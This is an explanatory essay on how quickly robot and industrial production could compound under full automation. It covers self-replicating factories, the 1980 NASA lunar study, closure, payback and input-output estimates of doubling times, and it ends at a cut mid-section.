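# Robots That Build Robots: How Fast Machine Production Could Compound, and the Jobs in Building Its Infrastructure

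## What it means for robots to build robots

Robots have helped make other robots since the early 1980s. A more ambitious idea is that machines could do all the work needed to make a robot, from mining and power generation to final assembly. The new robots would then help expand the mines, power plants and factories, so production would compound. Engineers first developed the idea in detail for the Moon, where workers are scarce. More recently, people who run or study AI companies have applied it to the ordinary economy, and to the chip factories and data centers that AI depends on.

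In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, described how robots could speed up their own production (Altman, 2025). He imagined people making the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", and those robots then running the whole supply chain, from digging and refining minerals to driving trucks and operating factories. They would build more robots, which would build more chip factories and data centers, and the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". Later that year, he told a trade show in Dubai that data centers able to build other data centers "aren't that far off", as Dayanand (2025) reported in *Sam Altman predicts AI will soon build robots and data centres*. Altman gave no date or growth rate in either statement, and the essay's scenario depends on robots being able to run the whole supply chain,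 including work such as copper refining, which is far harder than assembling a gearbox.

### The chain that reproduces

In Altman's picture, robots are built by a *self-reproducing chain*, a set of machines, factories and suppliers that together can make every part of themselves, though no single machine copies itself. A humanoid cannot smelt aluminum or etch a processor, but it works in the plants that do. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) likewise says that a large factory would count as self-replicating if it could fabricate and assemble all its own parts, even if none of its machines could replicate alone. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) records an old objection that an assembly line can make cars, but no number of cars could ever make an assembly line. The objection does not apply to the whole chain, because the economy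 also contains machines that make assembly lines, and other machines that make those.

By that standard, the world already has a self-reproducing chain that includes people. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an industrial nation as a growing, self-replicating "organism" of humans and machines working together. Nobody has built a chain that works without people. In *assisted production*, robots do some tasks while people, and suppliers who depend on people, do the rest. Under *full automation*, machines can do every task needed for production, physical and cognitive. Forecasts of very fast growth generally assume full automation, but readers can easily mistake them for claims about assisted production.

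The cognitive half matters because a factory needs planners, buyers and fault-finders as well as manual workers. *General AI* means AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that general AI could do the physical half too. Binder reasons that a system that can do every remote job can also operate a robot, since remote work already includes real-time control and spatial reasoning. Binder adds that current systems are not close to general AI.

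Most of the machines in such a chain don't need to look like people, so counting humanoids is a poor way to measure how far the chain has grown. Binder expects robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases of all sizes. Production requires dexterous hands today because engineers designed every process around workers who have them, but a robot can have a drill mounted on its arm instead of gripping one. Binder's longer series, *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), uses humanoids in its cost estimates only as a cautious bound, and notes that anyone automating deliveries would do better to build a self-driving vehicle than a robot driver.

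A better one is the *doubling time*, the time a stock of robots, machines or output takes to double. In ten years, Altman's first million robots would become about a billion if they doubled every year, but only four million if they doubled every five years.

### What a missing 5% does

*Closure* is the share of a production system's inputs, by mass, value or number of parts, that the system makes itself. Roboticists have treated 95% closure as a landmark. Freitas and Merkle recount that in 1995 Raj Reddy, then head of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, listed "95% self-replicating systems" among the things within reach in twenty years.

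Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and the chain makes 95% of it by value. Outside firms supply the other $1,500 worth, say the processors and bearings, and the robot cannot move without them. Suppose also that there are one million robots, which can make another million in a year, and that outside firms ship two million sets of the missing parts a year. The stock of robots grows to two million in the first year and four million in the second. In the third year the robots could make four million more, but there are parts for only two million, so the stock grows to six million, then eight, then ten. If *R* robots can each make *g* robots a year and outside firms ship *S* sets of parts a year, yearly output is the smaller of *gR* and *S*. Once *S* is smaller, adding robots to the assembly line does not raise output, and each doubling of the stock takes longer than the one before.

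At 95% closure, a dollar of outside parts goes into twenty dollars' worth of robot. At 99%, it would go into a hundred dollars' worth, so the same spending on outside parts would stretch five times as far. But this holds only if the chain can now make the part that was scarce. If processors were the limit, a chain that starts making its own bearings but still buys its processors gains nothing. In the long run, a chain that can't make an essential part can grow no faster than the outside supply of that part, unless it can use less of it.

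Similar arithmetic applies to tasks. Binder estimates that if people must still do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one. The economist Charles Jones is less optimistic. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls the tasks that machines cannot yet do "weak links" and argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of them. Binder's figure depends on how easily people can change jobs. Some welders could learn to inspect castings in months, but converting a car plant to make bearings, let alone chips, takes more than retraining its workers.

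Chips and bearings are often among the missing parts because making them takes specialized materials and machines. A frame is made by melting, casting, cutting and joining metal. The furnaces and presses that do this are largely made the same way, so that part of the loop closes after a few steps. A bearing needs hardened steel, ground to a much finer tolerance than a frame requires, on grinding machines whose own spindles turn on precision bearings. A chip needs purified silicon, specialty gases, optics and vacuum equipment, each with its own suppliers, and chips control nearly all of the machines involved. Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish the cases by counting how many new kinds of part the chain must add, on average, to make each part it already has. The list of parts eventually ends if that average is below one, and otherwise grows without end.

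Scale makes the problem worse, because a small workshop can cast frames, but a modern chip factory requires an enormous investment even if its owner wants only a few chips. Measuring closure by weight can hide this, since a humanoid's processors weigh very little but may still be a large part of its cost.

### From von Neumann to the Moon

The mathematician John von Neumann, who separately worked out how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output, was the first to study machine reproduction seriously. He had to deal with an argument that it was impossible. According to this argument, a machine must contain a description of itself in order to copy itself. Since the description is part of the machine, the description must also contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

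Von Neumann's solution, as Freitas and Gilbreath retell it, was a machine with a manipulating arm and a memory tape, floating in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks up parts one at a time, throws back any that the tape doesn't call for, and joins the rest together until it has built a second machine, complete except for a blank tape. It then copies its own tape onto the blank and switches the offspring on. The regress never starts because the machine uses the tape in two ways. It follows the tape as instructions while building, then copies the marks without interpreting them. Von Neumann later moved to a grid of identical cells, each with 29 possible states, and proved that a pattern in the grid could compute, construct and reproduce.

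The proof showed that a machine can, in principle, build a copy of itself. It left out the supply chain by assuming that the machine is surrounded by a sea of exactly the parts it needs, finished and free. Closure is the question of whether the machines can make those parts too.

At the end of the 1970s, a working group of NASA's advisory council considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting from 100 tons of equipment. The group estimated that an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years and that one that first built copies of itself would need fewer than 20, according to Freitas and Merkle. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, liked the idea and pressed a ten-week summer study in Santa Clara, California, to take it up in 1980, although the study's leaders had meant to avoid such a controversial subject. Four participants broke away to design the self-copying factory.

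Their "seed" had a mass of 100 tons, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. It included mining robots, a chemical plant to separate the elements in lunar soil, shops to make and assemble parts, and a roof of solar cells. It was meant to produce its own mass in one working year, a trial value the team chose and then sized the equipment to fit. The team's estimates of the power needed ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, which shows how rough the design was.

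From there the growth figures are arithmetic, but they depend heavily on one further assumption. If each unit builds only its own replica, the number doubles every working year. If all units join forces on the next one, two of them finish it in half a year and three in a third of a year, and every new unit starts contributing sooner. Output then grows about 2.7-fold a year. Freitas and Gilbreath tabulate both cases:

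| Working years | Calendar years | Tons per year, each unit building its own replica | Tons per year, all units cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1,236,700 |
| 18 | 36 | 13,107,200 | 3,686,551,700 |

The study's headline claim of a million tons a year after ten years applies to the cooperative case and counts only working years. In the table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the lunar night. With the same seed and one-year assumption, the slower schedule gives one twenty-fourth as much output after ten working years.

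Both schedules also assume closure, but the team's own calculations suggested that full closure would be hard to reach. The team estimated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. Reaching 90% closure took between 2 and 14 kilograms. Reaching 100% took 45 kilograms for a factory made from only 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 for one with the 84-element mix of American industry. The last 10% therefore required more soil than the first 90%. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and ship the remainder from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light, hard-to-make items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. That is sensible on the Moon, but a chain on Earth would have to get its vitamin parts from the human economy around it. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient machine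 economy could be.

A later lunar plan, *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, starts with incomplete closure and works up to full closure over about 20 years, with as little as 12 tons landed on the Moon in total. People would operate the equipment remotely until it could run itself. Estimates of what the industry would have by the end vary widely, from 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots to 40,000 tons and as many as 100,000 humanoids.

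NASA's new leadership declined to fund the lunar factory after 1981. The project's most useful legacy may be the team's proposed order of development, in which a robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, later make the parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from ore. The early robot-building factories were at the first stage. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc opened one in 1981 that ran unattended for one or two shifts a day. It failed commercially and closed, and Fanuc tried again in 1998 with a two-armed robot that assembled smaller robots by sight and touch. Freitas and Merkle call the robots there effectively self-replicating, "given parts". Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, write that factories in which robots construct other robots "have never existed in the real world". Fanuc's plants contradict that claim if final assembly counts,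 but the claim is much closer to the truth if the robots must also make the parts.

### Three views of where it leads

On the fast-growth view, which Binder holds, general AI would bring full automation, and physical output could then double roughly every year. On the slow-growth view, the parts and tasks that resist automation would keep growth much slower, perhaps for decades. Jones's weak links are one version of this argument. The third view is that building data centers, power plants, mines and factories will employ a great many people, including electricians, welders and engineers. This could hold alongside fast growth early on, before robots can do the construction too. Binder thinks it plausible that more people would move into factory work while the first boom lasted.

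## Why robot numbers could double within a year or two

More than a year before Binder's estimate, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought published *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they called a rough research note. They used ordinary business figures, such as the price of a robot and the wage of a laborer, to estimate how fast robots could multiply. An *industrial explosion* is growth in physical production that accelerates because machines make more and better machines.

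Factories have been making machines for two centuries without setting off runaway growth in the number of machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that this is because there are eventually too few people to work with the machines. If AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled workers, the number of machines could double many times before anything else stopped the growth.

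### From directed workers to tiny machines

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master mental work before physical work, so in the first stage they describe, *AI-directed human labor*, AI guides human workers. A manual worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that an AI could watch the job and give advice. The AI could also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run. They guess that this stage would raise physical output about tenfold. More productive workers would contribute a factor of about 2, better-run organizations about 3, and office workers switching to manual jobs another 2. They round the product, 12, to 10.

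The factor of 3 looks too high. It comes from studies of firms two standard deviations above the mean, which were 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. In the US government data used in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, a plant at the 90th percentile gets only about 50% more output than an average plant from the same inputs. Binder also thinks AI could close only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants, because the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error. Replacing 3 with 1.5 reduces the tenfold gain to sixfold, and applying Binder's one-third estimate would lower it further.

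The factor for workers could be wrong in the other direction. It relies on studies in which someone three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* passed on David Manheim's objection that a few workers may be far better than a bell curve would predict. Elsewhere in the note, Davidson and Hadshar cite a study in which a worker three standard deviations up is 25 times as productive as the median, so the factor depends heavily on which study is used.

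The gain happens only once, whatever its size, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Only the next stage, *fully autonomous robot factories*, allows growth to compound without people. Robots would gradually take over physical tasks, leaving people the ones they do relatively best, until robots did them all. Owners would probably use many of the early robots to make more robots, because that would be so profitable.

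The last stage is *nanotechnology*, in which machines build things at the scale of atoms. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to be faster because small things take less time to build. Bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms, and a small object has more surface for its mass, so it can take in material faster. Shrinking may help well before machines reach the scale of atoms. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* estimated that a machine shop staffed by people could double its capital in about a year, or in about five weeks if it ran around the clock, used shorter-lived equipment and made everything one-fifth the size. The engineer warned that ovens and electric motors don't speed up in this way.

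### Two ways to estimate the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar calculate that the world's stock of robots last doubled over six years. They ask how fast robots could double their own numbers, assuming today's physical technology and abundant, cheap AI to control it.

One way to estimate the doubling time is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value (their output minus what they bought from other firms). The note prints these figures in billions, but the ratio is the same. If all of that added value were new factories and machines, manufacturers could double their capital in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6).

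Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would slow doubling. The ratio also leaves out labor, which is roughly half the cost of making physical capital, and the robots that replaced workers would cost money too. But automated factories could run day and night, which they think would more than make up for the omitted labor cost. Their biggest adjustment is for better management by AI, which they say could shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, bringing it to a year or less.

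So this method gives one year instead of two mainly because of a guess about management, and that guess uses the same factors of 2 and 3 as the tenfold gain. The ratio also covers only manufacturing, but new factories need mines and power plants, and power plants require a lot of capital. The input-output estimates explained in the next section include both.

The other method uses *payback time*, the time a machine takes to produce output worth what it cost. An American manual laborer earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a humanoid could work three times the hours and, with AI directing it, get twice as much done per hour. Its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At their estimated cost of $100,000, within a range of $30,000 to $150,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months. If every robot's earnings went toward another robot, the number of robots would apparently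 double in five months too.

Cheaper robots shorten the payback time further. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Yet Binder's one-year doubling time for the whole automated economy is roughly eight times as long.

### Why payback time is too short

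The price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. If the owner spreads the cost of the factory over ten years, each year's robots cover a tenth of it. But doubling the whole stock of robots in a year requires new factories, and the robots have to cover the full cost of those factories within that year. The charge for factories is then ten times as high. In general, the charge is multiplied by the number of years over which owners normally spread the cost, divided by the doubling time in years.

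The effect is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the share of the robot's $100,000 price that pays for factories, and *D* the doubling time in years. The robot has to earn its full cost, including the higher charge for factories, in *D* years:

240,000 × *D* = 100,000 × [(1 − *s*) + 10*s*/*D*]

The doubling time is about 13 months if factories account for a fifth of a robot's price, about 19 months if they account for half, and just over two years if they account for all of it. The true share is larger than the assembly plant's share alone, because the price of every motor and battery includes part of the cost of the supplier's factory.

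Davidson and Hadshar check their correction at two years. Factory charges would be five times as high, but they say the robots would have time to earn six times as much as in five months. Two years is 4.8 times five months, not six, but their conclusion still holds because factories are only part of the cost.

Building quickly also costs more. A new factory takes one to two years to build. Doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks, a fiftyfold speedup that might be impossible without much better technology. These two corrections raise the estimated doubling time from five months to between one and two years.

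Davidson and Hadshar then reckon the doubling time would halve, to about a year or less, if human mental work now makes up half the cost of making a robot and AI does that work almost for free. That reduction seems too large. In the equation above, when factories make up the whole cost, halving the cost shortens a two-year doubling only to about 17 months. Cheaper mental work also doesn't shorten physical delays in construction, such as the time concrete takes to set. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the payback method than on the manufacturing ratio.

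The main text says that the first doublings might take "on the order of a year", but the appendix says "a few years", even though it has just listed more reasons growth could be fast, such as people helping to build the robots and existing factories converting to make them. The difference matters because a stock of robots that doubled every three years would grow only tenfold in a decade.

A doubling time of two years fits the paper's evidence best. The manufacturing ratio gives that figure before the guess about management is included, and the paper's cost corrections stop mattering at about two years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars also doubled roughly that fast when demand for them was high, although those industries could draw parts and workers from a much larger economy.

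All of this assumes that the robots' output goes entirely into growth. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its authors acknowledged that people today reinvest only about 20% of output and consume the rest. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long. Reinvesting half or more would slow growth much less. Binder finds that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which factories could double every two years if they only built more factories. If three-quarters of them did so, the number of factories would grow 1.75-fold every two years and double in about two and a half.

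### Growing on other people's money

MacAskill and Moorhouse do a similar payback calculation. The robot in their example costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, and does $250,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in under six months. They add that the number of robots could grow faster than reinvested earnings alone would allow, because investors would rush to put money into something that returns around 200% a year.

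Suppose there are a million such robots. After running costs, they earn $225 billion a year, enough to buy 2.25 million more. If outside investors add $500 billion, that buys another five million. The number of robots could then grow from one million to more than eight million in a year, if manufacturers could make that many.

But factories take time to build, even with plenty of money. MacAskill and Moorhouse say high-tech factories and power plants usually take one to three years, and their fastest example, Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, took ten months. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* also predicts that production would lag even if robots suddenly became capable, because factories would still have to build each robot from physical components.

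Converting existing factories would be quicker. According to 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots a year within five years if robots became capable enough, though it could take much longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that this would be about ten times the number of cars the industry makes, but that a car is about ten times as big and heavy as a humanoid.

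Outside money and converted factories can therefore make robots multiply faster than the chain can reproduce itself, but only while robots are a small part of the economy. Once the car factories have switched over, further growth needs new factories, and the full correction for their cost applies. Early growth in humanoid sales, however fast, will be a poor guide to how long later doublings would take.

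### How practice would speed growth up

The estimates so far keep the price of a robot fixed, but manufacturers usually get better with practice. An *experience curve*, or learning curve, shows how much the cost of a product falls each time the total number ever made doubles. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots became twice as easy to make, the same effort would produce twice as many robots, and their growth rate would double.

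They found no trustworthy data on robots, so they collected figures from other industries:

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Moore's law (the falling cost of computing) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest, which gives no raw data | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |

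They conclude from these that the number of robots would have to double one to five times for the growth rate to double once. If it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year, then the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. The stock would grow 512-fold in a little over five years, instead of the nine it would take at a constant growth rate. The pattern has to break at some point, because otherwise it would produce infinitely many robots within six years.

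Solar panels are an encouraging precedent for cheaper robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the price of solar panels has fallen by around 20% with each doubling of total capacity, or by about half every three doublings. If humanoids followed the same curve, a 100,000-fold increase in production would cut the cost of each one by about 97.5%, from $100,000 to $2,500.

There are good reasons to doubt that robots would follow such a curve. The figures for the whole economy, Moore's law and agriculture are based on total research spending rather than units made, so they apply to robots only if research doubles whenever the number of robots does. Curves can also flatten. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that the cost of firewood probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, even as people gathered vastly more of it, until machines arrived.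 One of the note's authors agreed that experience curves probably level off as a technology nears its limits, and that starting a new curve then requires research into new approaches.

The *construction lag*, the time between spending resources on a plant and the plant's first output, is a more serious problem. A plant that opens today used resources from an earlier, smaller economy, and the faster the economy grows, the smaller it was then. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* expresses this with a simple equation. If *a* is the growth rate without a lag, *L* the lag in years and *g* the actual growth rate, then

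*g* = *a* × *e*^(−*gL*)

Suppose that robots and factories would double in a year if new plants opened immediately, but that plants take a year to open. The doubling time is then about 19 months. If practice makes everything eight times cheaper, the doubling time falls to six months, compared with about six and a half weeks if there were no lag. Further cost reductions shorten the doubling time by less and less unless plants also open sooner. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories or infrastructure might also have a worse experience curve than robots and slow everything else down.

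### Flies, rats and a planet full of robots

Davidson and Hadshar use living things as a guide to how fast machines might eventually reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours but may be too simple to build anything else. Fruit flies, which have brains, grow from egg to adult in a week in warm conditions. A female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a pair could become about 200 adults in eight days, doubling roughly once a day. Rats, a more cautious comparison, can double in about six weeks.

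*The Industrial Explosion* concluded that days or weeks were a reasonable upper bound on how fast robot numbers could double. A reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible speed, and a co-author agreed that "upper bound" was wrong. Engineers might do better than evolution, but they might also do worse, because a fruit fly reproduces quickly but can't rebuild an economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse lean toward engineers doing better, because evolution can't accept a loss now to build something that will speed up growth later. Davidson and MacAskill were still discussing the case for weekly doublings in Forethought's 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*.

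The comparison with flies is weaker than it looks, because laboratory flies live on food that someone else has prepared, much as von Neumann's machine floated among finished parts. Duckweed, a floating plant that MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention, comes closer to making everything it needs from raw materials, though it can't make steel. It grows from sunlight, air and dissolved minerals, and can double in less than 48 hours.

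There is also the question of whether the Earth would fill up with robots before they became fast. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot needs 100 watts, about as much as a human body, and that robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That would power a hundred trillion robots. Since people had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids when they wrote, the number could grow a billionfold, or by nine factors of ten. Starting from a doubling time of one year, they apply their experience curves:

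| Case | Growth in robot numbers needed for a tenfold faster doubling | Doubling time when the Earth is full |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 100,000-fold | A few days |
| Median | 1,000-fold | A few hours |
| Aggressive | Tenfold | Less than a second |

In the aggressive case, the doubling time is about a thirtieth of a second. Light travels about 9,500 kilometers in that time, less than the diameter of the Earth, and ore could not reach a smelter before the next doubling. This impossible result casts doubt on the method as well as on that case. All three cases assume that an experience curve holds while production grows a billionfold.

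Energy sets a firmer limit. A power system has to run for some time before it has produced as much energy as it took to build, and an economy that depends on it can't grow faster than this allows. Today's solar panels take about a year to do this. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* (2026) calculates that if engineers made panels as light as possible and designed them to last only one year, a system with batteries and 1,000 kilometers of power lines could do it in about ten days. After accounting for delays and the energy needed to build the factories, Binder finds that energy production could double no faster than once every ten days to a month.

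That rules out the aggressive and median cases for any economy of this kind, and even the conservative case is too fast. But Binder allows that energy alone might not prevent a doubling time of several days if nanotechnology let machines do all their work beside their solar panels, without transporting anything.

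## How fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself

A robot economy would have to produce more than its own energy. A power plant needs steel, a steel mill needs electricity, and both need machine tools, which take steel and electricity to make. Davidson and Hadshar's estimates don't trace these dependencies, so they can't show which industries would hold back the others. In *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder traces them through the whole US economy by putting government statistics into a growth model that von Neumann devised in the early 1930s. His one-year doubling time comes from this model, and it lengthens to about two years if people consume a large share of output.

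### What industries need from each other

An *input-output table* records what each industry in a country buys from every other industry. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

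Every five years the Census Bureau asks American businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. This takes years, so the newest detailed tables cover 2017. They show, for example, how many dollars of aluminum go into each dollar of aircraft and how many dollars of electricity go into each dollar of aluminum. Companion tables show the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. A smelter uses up electricity every day but keeps its furnaces for decades, so a growth calculation has to treat electricity and furnaces differently.

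Von Neumann developed his growth model before Leontief's tables were available to provide data for it. He presented his paper at a Princeton seminar in 1932, and it appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945). It describes an economy as a list of processes, each turning certain amounts of some goods into certain amounts of others. The processes can be circular, so steel can be used to make machines that help make more steel. Doubling all the inputs doubles the outputs. People consume only what they need to keep working, and everything else goes back into production.

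Von Neumann proved that there is a state in which every good grows by the same factor each year, and that the available processes alone determine the greatest possible factor. If the processes use up more than they make, the factor is below one and the economy shrinks. The fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output is now called the *Von Neumann growth rate*.

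He also assumed that labor "can be expanded in unlimited quantities". This is false of human workers, who take about two decades to raise, but it would be nearly true under full automation, because factories would make the workers too. The model may therefore fit an automated economy much better than the human economy, which it fits poorly.

### The balance equation and a toy case

Binder's version starts from bookkeeping. An economy that doesn't trade with anyone can use each industry's output in four ways:

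output = intermediate inputs + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + consumption

For steel, the intermediate inputs are the sheet that goes into this year's cars. Replacement is the steel in new trucks that take over from scrapped ones, new capital is the steel in additional factories, and consumption is the steel in things like kitchen knives. With one such line for every industry, the equation becomes

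*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx* + *c*

Here *x* is the list of outputs, *A* gives the inputs that each industry uses up per dollar of output, *D* the replacements it needs, *B* the capital it must have in place, and *c* consumption. The growth rate, *g*, multiplies only the capital. An industry growing at 50% a year has to increase its capital by half each year, so faster growth requires a larger share of output to go into new capital. Binder finds the Von Neumann growth rate by setting consumption to zero and solving for the highest *g* that the economy can sustain.

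A toy case with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an economy makes only machines and energy. Making one machine a year takes 0.2 units of energy a year and one machine of capital. Making one unit of energy a year takes three machines of capital. Nothing wears out and nobody consumes anything. To produce one machine a year, the economy needs one machine in the workshop and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 machines in the power plant. It therefore has 1.6 machines making one new machine a year:

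*g* = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 3) = 1 ÷ 1.6 = 0.625 a year

New machines start work at once and help build others, so growth compounds continuously. The doubling time is then 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, which gives 1.1 years.

If a unit of energy needs six machines instead of three, the economy needs 2.2 machines to make one new machine a year. Growth falls to 0.45 a year. The doubling time rises by only about 40%, to 1.5 years, because most of the original machines were in the workshop.

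The other two uses of output slow growth similarly. If a tenth of the original 1.6 machines wear out each year, replacing them takes 0.16 of each new machine, and growth falls from 0.625 to 0.525. If instead people take half of all new machines for their own use, growth halves to 0.31 and doubling takes 2.2 years.

Von Neumann also proved that the greatest growth rate equals the interest rate at which no process makes a profit. In the toy case, suppose a machine's price is 1 and the interest rate is *r*. A unit of energy ties up three machines, so it has to sell for 3*r*. A machine maker pays 0.2 × 3*r* for energy and *r* for the use of one machine, and receives 1. With no profit, 1.6*r* = 1, so *r* = 0.625, the same as the growth rate. At interest rates this high, owners would choose very different equipment than they do today, which matters for Binder's faster estimates.

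### What the US data give

Binder applies the equation to 398 sectors of the US economy, using 2017 production methods. The capital includes about $27 trillion of private buildings and equipment. He adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, because industries depend on them without owning them.

He then replaces all the workers. For physical work, a $30,000 robot body running nearly around the clock replaces about four full-time employees. Every job also needs *compute*, the computing capacity available for training and running AI. Binder prices a server with eight AI chips at $425,000, including its share of the data center, and estimates that it replaces about 130 workers. That figure relies on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a thousand trillion operations a second is plausibly enough to match a human brain. Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

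The growth rate depends on how many hours plants run. At "emergency" use, every plant has staff around the clock, as in a wartime mobilization, but still stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. Binder expects an automated economy to run somewhere between that and the theoretical maximum, in which no plant ever stops. Each row below adds a cost to the row above it, and the rates are per year:

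| Included in the estimate | Plants run as they do now | Emergency use | No stops at all | Doubling time at emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and compute | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
| Doubled capital needs in mining, oil and gas | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
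| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

All of these figures assume full automation and don't predict when, or whether, it will happen. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. That's fair, and Binder himself writes that the usual forecast of slow growth may be right, but only as a prediction that full automation won't happen.

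Economists who doubt full automation often agree that it would greatly raise growth. In a podcast from Stanford GSB (2026), Jones said that if AI and robots could do every task, the standard models would "lead growth to explode". Trammell and Korinek likewise find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if research were not automated. Economists disagree mostly about the tasks that resist automation, which Jones and Tonetti treat as the limit on everything else.

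In Binder's table, making robots and compute ten times as expensive lowers the growth rate at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.46, so doubling takes 1.5 years instead of 0.9. This drop of about two-fifths is significant, although Binder writes in his August 2026 article that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. Growth would still be very fast by any historical standard.

Testing a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and compute may also not go far enough. Going from free labor to the central cost adds about 0.07 years to the doubling time, and going to ten times that cost adds about 0.7. If the pattern continued, a hundred times the central cost would give a doubling time of around eight years. Binder, commenting as djbinder, agrees that compute costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth substantially, but he doesn't expect them to last, because the cost of running AI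 keeps falling.

The figures for how much capital an industry needs per dollar of output also cover only about 70 broad industries, so each of the 398 detailed sectors takes the average of its group. A chip factory, for example, has the same assumed capital needs as electronics in general. When a reader suggested that chips might be the bottleneck, Binder was skeptical because chips make up a small share of the capital, but he acknowledged that a larger sector could hide a problem.

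Binder has good evidence that the result isn't peculiar to the United States. With free labor and plants running as they do now, the rates for 18 rich countries mostly fall between 0.39 a year (Germany) and 0.68 (France). The average is 0.54, which is also the US figure in this cruder, 45-sector version. Ireland and Britain have higher rates, but he excludes them because of problems in their data. These countries use similar technology, so their agreement helps check the statistics but doesn't test the assumption that robots could do the work.

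### An economy of machinery, metal and construction

An economy growing at its maximum rate would make very different things from today's. Binder compares the shares of output:

| Sector | Share today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
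| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centers | – | 0.5% |

The six established sectors in the table grow from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. If people consume nothing, an industry can sell only to other industries, which either use up its products or keep them as capital, so restaurants and clothing stores mostly disappear. Capital consists largely of buildings and machines, which take metal to make, so demand shifts to construction, machinery and metals. Machinery expands most, to 16 times its present share, because all factories need machines, including the factories that make them.

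Robots and data centers together account for less than 2% of output. Most of what this economy builds is ordinary industrial plant, so the price of a robot matters much less here than in a simple payback calculation.

An economy can't grow this fast until it has the right mix of industries. *The AI industrial explosion* notes in its second part that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal.

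### Ore, oil and waiting

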